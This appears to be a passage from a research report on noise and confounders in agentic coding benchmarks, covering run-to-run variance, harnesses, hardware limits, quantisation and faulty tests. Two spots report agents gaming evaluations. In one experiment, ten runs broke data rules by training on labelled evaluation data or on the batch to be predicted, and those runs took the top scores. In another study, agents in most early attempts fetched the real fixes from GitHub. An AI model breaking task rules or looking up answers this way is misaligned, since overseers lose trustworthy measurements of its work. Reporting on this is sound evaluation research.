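The remedy is batch-invariant computation, which divides each sum in the same way whatever the batch size. For the attention step, in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, this means fixing the size of the pieces rather than their number. A sum over 1,000 entries, for example, is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the computation was slower. In a test with a model of 8 billion parameters on one graphics processor, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the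 standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. Matrix multiplication alone lost about 20% of its speed.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same problem in SGLang, another program for serving models. It attributes the problem to changing batch sizes and also to a cache that reuses earlier work on prompts that begin the same way.

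An engineer who runs a small model on one workstation can keep the hardware fixed and send one request at a time, so other people's traffic does not affect the results. Someone who rents a frontier model has no such control. The small model's results are therefore easier to reproduce, but this does not change its expected score. Even with batch-invariant computation, outputs can differ between processor types or software versions, and between runs whenever the temperature is above zero.

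### Tools, timing and networks

Even if the model's arithmetic were perfectly repeatable, runs could still differ because the agent's environment varies. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) found several examples in the logs of agents that were building websites. A development server took a variable time to start, so an agent that queried it too early got an error and tried to fix a problem that didn't exist. Commands had a 60-second limit, and a slow network pushed some steps over it in one run but not in another. Directory listings also came back in different orders, which led agents to edit different files first.

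Web-Bench has 50 web projects with 20 tasks each. The tasks in a project build on one another, and if an agent fails one twice, the benchmark skips the rest. Yang and colleagues used it to test whether automatic diagnostic feedback helps after a failed first attempt, running each model with and without the feedback. Since the feedback arrives only after the first attempt at a task, they treat differences between first attempts as noise. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail for MiniMax M2.7, and 104 of 820 (12.7%) for GLM-5, both large open-weight models.

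These flip rates reflect more than chance, because feedback that rescues one task also lets the agent reach later tasks, and those count as differences too. The projects in which Yang and colleagues switched the feedback off are cleaner evidence, and they also show large swings. In one, MiniMax M2.7 completed half the tasks in one run and none in the other. Sequential tasks exaggerate small differences because an early failure keeps the agent from reaching any later task. Yang and colleagues attribute the variation to tools rather than the model's output, but they did not separate the two causes, and the hosted models they used can give different answers even at temperature 0.

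### Ten runs of the same 500 tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the most thorough measurement on a standard coding benchmark of how much results vary between identical runs. It covers three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified. The two small ones are Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding agents. (DeepSWE-preview is unrelated to DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve.) The third, Devstral-2, is large, with 123 billion parameters.

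Bjarnason and colleagues ran each model in two harnesses. They wrote nano-agent themselves, so none of the models could have trained on it. The other harness, R2E-Gym, was used to train DeepSWE-preview. They tested each model in each harness at its developer's suggested temperature and at 0. They ran each of these twelve combinations ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

| Model | Harness | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
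|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the ten runs. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent scored from 28.8% to 32.4% at its suggested temperature. The standard deviation is a better measure of noise than the range, because the range grows with the number of runs. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that level, two runs of the same system differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, so a 2-point improvement announced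 after one run of each version may be noise.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs, although many testers expect it to. The spread was larger in four of them, but with only ten runs per combination these increases could be due to chance. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average by 11 points in nano-agent and by 15 in R2E-Gym, while the other two models' averages hardly moved. A tester who chose temperature 0 to make the comparison cleaner would have badly underrated this small model.

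Bjarnason and colleagues compared the full records of pairs of runs on the same task and located the first token that differed. It came within the first 1% of the record. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at a temperature of 1.0 and token 56 at 0, so temperature 0 delays the split by a few dozen tokens in a record thousands of tokens long. An early difference in wording may not affect the result, since two runs can phrase the same plan differently and end with the same patch.

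A small early difference between runs sometimes changes the result. In one task, the model had to change Django's Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages, so that a program could loop over the pages directly. Qwen3-32B attempted this twice in nano-agent at temperature 0, and its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. It then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. The first run searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the task.

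Repeated attempts also show how consistently a model solves the same tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and only 15.5% all five times (pass^5). Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with 63.5% for pass@1, 76.2% for pass@5 and 49.1% for pass^5. But consistency depends on the harness as well as the model. In R2E-Gym at temperature 0, Devstral-2 had the study's largest increase from pass@1 to pass@5, at 24.9 points.

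### How many runs a comparison needs

The earlier calculation of how many tasks a comparison needs has a counterpart for runs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true gap between two systems, each system needs

n ≥ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ²/Δ²

runs for the usual 80% power at the 5% level. Bjarnason and colleagues filled in the lowest, median and highest standard deviations that they had observed:

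| True gap | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

These numbers apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks, and they answer only whether two systems differ on those particular tasks.

Smaller benchmarks need many more runs to detect the same gap between models. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks. If results on each task vary as much between runs as they do in SWE-bench Verified, the score from one run has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Detecting a 5-point gap would then take about 9 runs of each model, and a 2-point gap about 51. Alibaba and Anthropic each made five runs, which would be enough to reliably detect a gap of about 6.4 points, roughly Opus 4.6's lead over Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's table.

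### One task, 52 times

A team that wants one job done faces a different kind of noise from a tester who averages over hundreds of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied this noise by repeating a single machine-learning task. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and has up to 40 experiments to improve it. The program's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. The original program scores 0.7148.

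The main experiment paired three harnesses with two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, with 52 runs for each of the six pairings. The averages of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation within a single pairing (0.0107), so a few runs per pairing could not rank them reliably. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared the three-run averages of two harnesses on the same model, the harness that was worse overall came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws of three runs each.

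They then ran the same three harnesses with GLM-5.3, a larger model from the same family as GLM-5.3 Flash. It scored 0.0091 higher on average (95% interval 0.0066 to 0.0115), a difference of 7.1 standard errors. With one run of each model, however, the smaller one still beat it 28% of the time. The standard error is very small because it describes the average of about 150 runs per model, but the gap between the models is only 0.87 times the standard deviation of a single run. Detecting this gap reliably would take about 21 runs of each model, and detecting the largest differences between harnesses on the same GLM model would take between 39 and 113.

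If someone tries a small model and a frontier model once each on a favourite task, and the two are as close as these, the weaker one will look better more than a quarter of the time. Many people can therefore honestly report that the weaker model did better, even though its expected score is still lower.

Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores, so choosing a program by score alone would probably have selected one that broke the rules. Five of the ten added the labelled evaluation data to their training data, and the other five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. Removing all ten lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the differences between the pairings' averages. None of the runs had access to the hidden flights, so the extra training data may have produced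 a real improvement, although the task did not allow its use.

With rule-breaking attempts excluded, repeating a run is an easy way to get a better program. Keeping the best of three attempts, judged on the evaluation data, raised the median result by 0.0081, and keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. The main benefit was a lower risk of a poor result, since the low end of the results rose more than the high end.

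The best of three attempts with GLM-5.3 Flash had a median of 0.7473, nearly the same as the 0.7482 for a single attempt with GLM-5.3. At list prices GLM-5.3 costs about fifteen times as much per run, so the three attempts together cost about a fifth as much as the single one. Repeating runs this way works only if there is a reliable way to choose the best attempt, and here the evaluation data ranked the programs almost exactly as the hidden flights did. For an ordinary bug fix, the price comparison would also have to include the engineer's time for reading the candidate patches.

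It is unclear how well these numbers apply to other work. The study covers one dataset and one kind of job, and it uses a continuous score, whereas most coding tasks are scored pass or fail. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran GLM-5.3 a day after GLM-5.3 Flash, through a hosted service that may have changed in between, although a smaller same-day comparison found a similar gap. They also tested all the programs on flights from the following year. Only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained, and the larger model's lead shrank to 0.0027. That lead is 0.44 standard deviations of a single run on the new data, so detecting it would take about 82 runs of each model.

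### Unstable tasks and stable averages

A benchmark average can stay steady while many of the results behind it change. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran GLM-5.1, a large open-weight model, five times through 16 programming scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user. Of the 32 cases, 15 passed the automatic checks every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Yet the benchmark's overall quality index, which averaged 67.3 out of 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points.

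Much of this apparent stability comes from the way the index is built. The index averages six measures. Five are ratings by another language model, and these ratings varied little. The sixth, the share of cases that pass the automatic checks, accounts for 60.5% of the index's variance, according to Podivilov and colleagues. Based on their counts of passes per case, the pass rate alone has a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs, if the cases vary independently. A small error bar on a composite index is therefore weak evidence that the pass rate is repeatable.

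In a larger benchmark the pass rate is steadier because lucky and unlucky results largely cancel, but many individual results still change. The median standard deviation in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues was 1.5 points. Again assuming independence, this implies that about 22% of the tasks, or 110 out of 500, change their result between two runs, while the total score typically moves by a point or two.

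Someone choosing a model for thousands of small jobs can rely on its average score, which stays steady between runs. An engineer who hands over one task faces much more uncertainty than the average shows, and a model that gains 2 points on a benchmark will seem no more predictable on any particular task.

### Whether weaker models vary more

The evidence on whether small models are less consistent than frontier models depends on how one measures consistency. Some engineers cite lower consistency as the reason for the difference they notice between the two.

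The weakest system that Bjarnason and colleagues tested also varied the least between runs, measured in percentage points. Qwen3-32B in nano-agent scored 16.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points at its suggested temperature. A model's score has little room to vary when it fails or solves nearly every task. The spread is greatest when there are many tasks that the system solves in some runs but not in others.

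As a share of successes, weaker models do tend to be less dependable. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, gave 284 tasks in understanding code, writing tests and restructuring programs to frontier models and large open-weight models, three times each. These results come from the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Kind | Average attempt | All three attempts | Share kept |
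|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | frontier | 38.9% | 27.1% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | frontier | 38.0% | 28.9% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | frontier | 31.8% | 21.1% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | large open-weight | 24.0% | 11.6% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | frontier | 23.7% | 11.3% | 48% |
| Kimi K2.5 | large open-weight | 19.1% | 9.9% | 52% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | large open-weight | 15.2% | 6.0% | 39% |

The last column divides the share of tasks solved in all three runs by the average score. The result is 76% for GPT-5.4 and only 39% for MiniMax M2.5. Part of this difference follows from the averages themselves, because a model with a higher average usually has more tasks that it solves almost every time. GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same average and are equally consistent, even though only GLM-5 is open-weight. The top three models, however, are more consistent than their averages alone would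 predict. Under the curve that Wang fitted to other benchmarks, a model with GPT-5.4's average of 38% would solve about 21% of tasks in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 solved 28.9%. Language models grade part of each task in SWE Atlas, so some of the inconsistency may come from the grader.

These results show that models with nearly equal averages can differ in consistency. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, averaged 31.6%, almost the same as Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent, but Sonnet solved only 14.4% of the tasks all three times, against 21.1% for Opus. No small open-weight model was tested, so the results don't show whether a small model that ties with a frontier model is less consistent. Sonnet 4.6 did tie with Qwen3.6-27B at 59% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. With five runs each, Alibaba and Anthropic could calculate pass^5 for both models and compare their consistency, but the companies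 published only the averages.

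## The harness, the machine and the served copy of the model

A score can reflect an advantage in one model's set-up as well as chance. Alibaba and Anthropic used the same harness when Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but many comparisons between a small open-weight model and a frontier model don't even do that. The two models may have different tools, machines and time limits, and an engineer's local copy of the small model may behave differently from the copy its developer tested.

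### Tools and the format of a tool call

The simplest harnesses give the model only the bash command line, so it must write commands for everything it does. Others add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Sukhareva describes a developer who tried to reproduce Qwen's published 53.5% on SWE-Bench Pro and got about 28% with bash alone. After the developer added one tool, which replaces a given piece of text in a file, the score rose to 50.7%, with a confidence interval that included the published figure.

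Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness in which they could change one part at a time. They tested one small open-weight model, Nemotron-3 30B, and three large ones, with one run per setting. These are their results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Full harness | Bash only | No planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
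| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 128B | 68.6% | 45.4% | 69.0% |

Without the file tools, the small model lost more than half its score. It kept calling tools it had learned to use in training, which this version of the harness didn't have. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 66% of its bash-only attempts ended after such calls, and the average attempt shrank from 71 turns to 15. The largest Nemotron model did better with bash alone because it could combine several operations in one command. Each SWE-bench task also cost about half as much. But a model's strength only partly explains how it does without the file tools. The Mistral model lost 23 points on SWE-bench with bash alone, and in a third of those attempts it never edited a file.

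Planning here means the harness makes the model write a list of steps, keep it up to date and reread it at every turn. The small model ended 69% of its SWE-bench attempts without editing any file when it had no plan, compared with 28% when it had one. For the two strongest models, planning barely changed the score but cut the cost by about 30%, mostly because they spent less time rechecking finished edits.

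The choice of harness changes the measured gap between models. Nemotron-3 550B leads Nemotron-3 30B by 41 points in the full harness and by 59 with bash alone. The bare harness favours the stronger model in this case, though a tester might choose it because it seems neutral.

A small difference in tool-call format can also have a large effect. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3.8 Flash Next on 55 tasks in desktop programs, which differ from coding work. The model averaged 81.6 out of 100 with one format for mouse and keyboard actions and 28.9 with another, with all other settings the same. In one task, the second format required each screen coordinate as a plain whole number, but the model sent a list containing the number. It made the same mistake three times and scored zero, although it had completed the task with the first format.

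### Long attempts and the context window

A model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once. In a long attempt, file contents, search results and test logs can fill the window. Some harnesses then stop the attempt, even if the patch is half finished. Others shorten or summarise the older text and continue.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared these two approaches using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, stored at 4 bits per parameter. In the control setting, the harness kept the whole history and stopped when the window was full. In the other setting, once the text filled half the window, the harness began shortening all but the newest four tool results, keeping the beginning and end of each. In one Django task, it cut a 26,684-character result to 512 characters. This version also warned the model when it was repeating a failing command,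 and corrected or blocked a few predictable command errors.

| Context window | Solved with full history | Solved with managed history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 of 169 | 72 of 169 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 of 169 | 87 of 169 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 of 169 | 101 of 169 |

In the smallest context window, the managed version solved 34 tasks that the control failed and failed 5 that the control solved. The benefit disappeared when the window had plenty of room, so the changes probably helped mainly by letting the model finish its attempts. It took about twice as many turns to finish them. With the same settings, Qwen3.8-27B solved 54 tasks, up from 32, and two other open-weight models also improved.

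Lewis made one attempt per task in each setting and tested the managed package only as a whole, so the separate effect of each change is unknown. It is also uncertain how far the gain extends to other codebases. When Lewis treated each repository as one observation and corrected for running several tests, the rise from 43 to 72 was no longer significant. A similar rise on SWE-Bench Pro, from 31 to 72 of 316 tasks, remained significant.

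Running out of context can hide a large difference between models, because skill at writing patches doesn't help a model that the harness stops while it is still reading. Fan and colleagues tested models with a window of 32,000 tokens and no context management, and Nemotron-3 30B scored 9.4% while Nemotron-3 550B scored 6.4%. With any of their four methods of managing the context, the larger model led by at least 30 points. Without management, 79% of attempts ran out of context, averaged over the four models.

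### Harnesses built for particular models

Developers often train coding models on records of agents at work. The models learn the tools and habits of the harness that produced those records, and may do worse in another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained this way lost up to 29 points after a change of harness, while the base models varied far less. In the ten-run experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the large open-weight model Devstral-2 also scored about 29 points lower in one harness than in the other.

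Frontier companies also design harnesses around their own models. *kw-bench* (2026) lists what its testers had to change to run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large open-weight model, in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Claude Code had no information about the size of the model's context window. Codex CLI limits unknown models to 272,000 tokens, although this one accepts a million, and it shortens long histories through a service that only OpenAI offers. The testers also had to switch off Codex CLI's patch and search tools, because the model could not call them over its connection to the harness. Someone who tests a small model in one of these harnesses with the default settings may be putting it at a disadvantage.

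*Harness-Bench* (2026) includes a striking example from 26 multimodal tasks, which combine text with other material such as images. The scores are averages out of 100:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (frontier) | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (small open-weight) | 69.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemma4-31B (small open-weight) | 45.1 | 17.8 |

Qwen3.8-27B's average score ties with a frontier model's in Claude Code but is 21 points behind in Codex CLI. However, the averages include partial credit, and Qwen3.8-27B earned full marks on 8 of the 26 tasks in both harnesses. Codex CLI is also not bad for every outside model. GLM-5.3 Flash, another open-weight model, scored 18 points higher there than in Claude Code.

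### How much a change of harness usually matters

Large effects like these may not be typical. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated some runs with nothing changed. The repeats showed how much results vary when the harness stays the same, which most studies of harnesses don't measure. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating a run unchanged. Changing the model altered the result on 26%.

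Most of the differences were also small on the benchmark's other tasks. These are first-run scores for three of the models:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (frontier) | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (small open-weight) | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (small open-weight) | 69.7% | 71.5% | 66.6% |

Opus 5.5 leads Qwen3.8-27B in all three harnesses, but the lead ranges from about 14 to 23 points. The Qwen scores cover up to 445 tasks, and the Opus scores cover a random 391 of them.

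Most of that range comes from OpenCode, probably because of how it handles responses that reach the length limit. Every harness or server limits the length of a single response, and Qwen3.8-27B often reached the limit. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, so 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and repeated the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This increase fits the explanation but is not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

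Two other studies found that the harness affects cost more than success. HarnessTax, a 2026 study by Pan and colleagues, tested seven models in three harnesses on samples of 30 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, who found in their own experiment that a larger model's advantage depended on the harness, say HarnessTax reported much larger differences in cost than in success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and the large open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

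However, *How good is your harness?* analysed Terminal-Bench 2.0 results and concluded that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model. In a listing of Terminal-Bench 2.1 results by the data company Snorkel AI, Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model of late 2025, scores 73.9% in the Terminus-2 harness and 65.8% in Google's own. Epoch AI reports that SWE-bench Verified scores differ between harnesses by up to 11 points for GPT-5, a frontier model of 2025, and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open-weight model.

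Part of the disagreement may come from how well testers connect each harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. They used three mature harnesses themselves and checked the remaining differences in set-up. With that much care, changing the harness seems to shift most models' scores by a few points, while a mismatch in tools, formats or limits can lower a score by tens of points. A small open-weight model is probably more exposed to such mismatches than a frontier model, which usually runs in a harness that its own developer has tested.

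### The 90.0% reported for Qwen3.6-27B

Sukhareva reports that an independent researcher got 90.0% on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3.6-27B in Claude Code. The model's official score is 77.2%, 2.4 points below Sonnet 4.6's 79.6%, so the new set-up added 12.8 points. Runs of the same system on these 500 tasks typically have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so chance can't explain a rise of that size.

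Claude Code alone probably can't explain it either. Both small Qwen models that Liu and Han tested scored slightly lower in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, and a Claude Code lead of more than about one point would fall outside their 90% intervals. Their results also provide a check on the 90.0%. Qwen3.8-27B, the successor of Qwen3.6-27B, solved about 75% of the easier and harder tasks combined in Claude Code, while Opus 5.5 solved about 93%. If 90.0% measured single attempts under comparable conditions, Qwen3.6-27B would be about 15 points above its successor and close to Opus 5.5, a much newer frontier model.

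Internet access may be the biggest difference in test conditions. Liu and Han blocked it after finding that in 71% of their early attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent had fetched the real fix from GitHub. When the coding-tool company Cursor restricted the internet and hid each project's later history on SWE-Bench Pro, the frontier model Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

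Extra attempts could have a similar effect. If a harness tries a task several times and submits the best patch, the result is no longer pass@1. In the ten-run experiments, Devstral-2's pass@5 was 12.7 points above its pass@1, almost exactly the size of the unexplained rise. But a real system would need a good way to pick the right patch to get the same gain.

None of this shows that the researcher's agent looked up answers or made several attempts. But the 90.0% and 79.6% scores come from systems that differ in more than the model, so they can't establish that Qwen3.6-27B is better than Sonnet 4.6. Establishing that would require running Sonnet 4.6 in the same set-up, with the same network access and number of attempts.

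Company announcements can contain the same kind of mismatch. Sukhareva notes that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tested Kimi K3 in its own harness and compared it with each competitor's best score in any harness. Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Moonshot's harness and 85.0% when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran it in a different one.

### Processors, memory and time

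The computer the agent works on can also change the score. Anthropic noticed this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 results did not match the official leaderboard. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes its tests of one Claude model in one harness under six resource settings. The strictest setting limited each task to exactly its recommended processors and memory, and the loosest had no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

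Under the strictest setting, the system shut down any container that exceeded its memory allowance, even for a moment, and 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut this to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that had hit these errors would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points while successes rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let the agent take approaches that had been impossible before.

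One task, for example, is to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some language models start by installing a large set of standard Python packages, and the installation fails when there is little memory. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions, which works under either memory limit. Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

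This matters for the tie at 59%. Anthropic capped Sonnet 4.6 at three times the recommended resources, while Alibaba gave Qwen3.6-27B a fixed allowance that was probably closer to no limit. If Qwen3.6-27B benefits from extra memory as much as Claude did, the more generous setting could have raised its score by up to 4 points. However, Anthropic did not test Qwen, and it says it has not rigorously checked models other than its own.

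Alibaba also allowed three hours per task. If a workstation generates 30 tokens per second and a hosted service generates 90, the workstation can produce at most 27,000 tokens in 15 minutes and the service 81,000. In three hours, the workstation can produce 324,000, which may be enough to finish the task. A longer limit can therefore reduce the advantage of a faster service.

Small models may also need more tokens to get the same result. In *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal scores in Claude Code, but Qwen used about 1.4 million tokens per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 100,000. Claude Code also called Qwen an average of 49 times per task, compared with 14 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A token or step limit too high to affect GPT-5.6 Sol could have stopped many of Qwen's attempts.

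Time limits don't always matter, though. In Liu and Han's tests on the hardest SWE-bench tasks, nine of Qwen3.8-27B's attempts in OpenCode reached a limit of 96 minutes. With a much longer limit, none ran out of time, but the number of solved tasks changed by only one, apparently because most of those nine attempts were stuck.

Frontier models can run into limits too. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench gives every task eight hours so that frontier models rarely run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum response length, and the testers had not switched on a setting that allows longer responses. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The benchmark's limits can also be too low. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1, including eight that had provided too few resources for at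 least one valid approach.

Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they write before acting. Higher effort often helps on hard tasks but uses more of the time and token limits, so the best setting can depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned reasoning off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses. There were only 45 tasks, so these changes could partly be due to chance. A comparison should at least report the effort setting for both models, because a frontier model's results at its default setting may not hold at maximum effort.

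### Quantisation and the local copy

Developers usually publish scores for a model running on their own servers. An engineer who downloads it often gets a quantised version. Quantisation replaces each parameter with the nearest value on a coarse scale. In a simple 4-bit method, the software takes a group of parameters w, divides the largest absolute value in the group by 7 to get a step size s, and stores each parameter as a whole number q from −7 to 7:

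q = round(w/s)

When the model runs, the software uses s · q in place of w. For example, a group with the values 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04 has a step size of 0.10. The stored numbers are 7, −3, 1 and 0, and the model computes with 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0, so the smallest parameter no longer has any effect. One unusually large value makes the steps coarser for its whole group, so practical methods use small groups and often keep the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

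Quantisation errors shift the scores of possible next tokens, much as rounding errors on a busy server do. Repeating the benchmark partly averages out the server's errors because they vary from run to run, but it doesn't remove the quantisation errors, which are fixed in the model file.

It is hard to tell from the studies above how much lower precision hurts performance on long coding tasks, because Lewis ran every model at 4 bits, Liu and Han ran the small Qwen models at 16, and they used different selections of tasks. A proper test would run 4-bit and 16-bit copies of one model in the same harness on the same large set of tasks. If the copies disagree on 13% of tasks, as repeated runs did in Liu and Han's hardest set, reliably detecting a loss of 3 points takes about 1,130 tasks with one attempt each. An engineer who notices no difference between the copies on 20 jobs has learned very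 little about a loss of that size.

A shorter context window may hurt performance more than the rounding does. Running a model takes memory for the intermediate results for the tokens in its context, in addition to the parameters. On a graphics card with 24 gigabytes, a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits leaves about 10 gigabytes for everything else, so engineers often set a shorter window than the model supports.

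In Lewis's control results, with the same 4-bit file and the full history, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 43 of 169 tasks (25%) in a window of 20,480 tokens and 102 (60%) in a window of 262,144. Lewis ran the window sizes one after another with some changes to the software in between, so the window may not account for the entire difference. But a user with a short window and a simple harness could get less than half the performance the same file is capable of, and could easily blame the model.

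### Templates, parsers and providers

The serving software uses a chat template to convert a conversation into one long text, with markers for where each message begins and ends, before passing it to the model. The model learned one particular format in training, and an outdated or faulty template produces text that differs slightly from that format. The model's answers may still be readable but become less reliable.

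A tool call goes through a similar conversion in the other direction. The model writes the call as text, and a program called a parser turns it into a structured request for the harness. If the parser is written for different markers or punctuation, it may pass the call on as ordinary text. The harness then does nothing, so the attempt can fail even though the model chose the right action. An engineer who sets up a local copy is responsible for both pieces of software, whereas a frontier company maintains them for its own service.

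These faults also affect companies that host open-weight models. Epoch AI tested several large open-weight models from 2025, including GPT-OSS 120B and GLM-4.6, through different providers. It used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and averaged four runs. Every model's score differed between providers. Some providers cut answers short or returned empty ones, and some allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Others refused requests because of heavy traffic. One provider never received the reasoning-effort setting, so GPT-OSS performed the same at all three levels.

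Epoch AI counted a question as failed if errors persisted after three retries. It does not do this for its regular scores, so its experiment better shows what can go wrong for a careless tester than what happens in a typical published result. Providers also did worse with the recently released GLM-4.6 than with older models. These faults tend to disappear over time, but early independent scores for a new open-weight model may be too low. This bias favours frontier models, which testers usually reach through the developer's own service.

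The interface between the harness and the model can affect scores even when the developer serves the model itself. On tau-bench, which tests how an agent deals with simulated customers, MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one that many tools use, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Results obtained through a generic interface may therefore understate the ability of either an open-weight or a frontier model.

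Hosted models can also change after a tester has measured them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the names of the models they used, but point out that the build, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time. Customers of a closed frontier model can't inspect any of these. Anthropic has seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because response times depend on traffic, though it has not measured the effect. An engineer who keeps a downloaded model and its software unchanged can repeat a test a year later on the same system. If a hosted frontier model gives a different result a year later, the service might have changed.

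## Tests that reject correct work or accept faulty work

Even when two models run with the same harness, machine and limits, grading errors can make their scores misleading. Many coding benchmarks take their tests from a project's history. A developer wrote those tests to confirm one fix, but the benchmark uses them to judge every other fix, so some correct patches fail and some faulty ones pass.

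### Four kinds of fault

Some tests require a detail that the task never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make Pylint's diagram generator read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The project's own fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error before any test runs.

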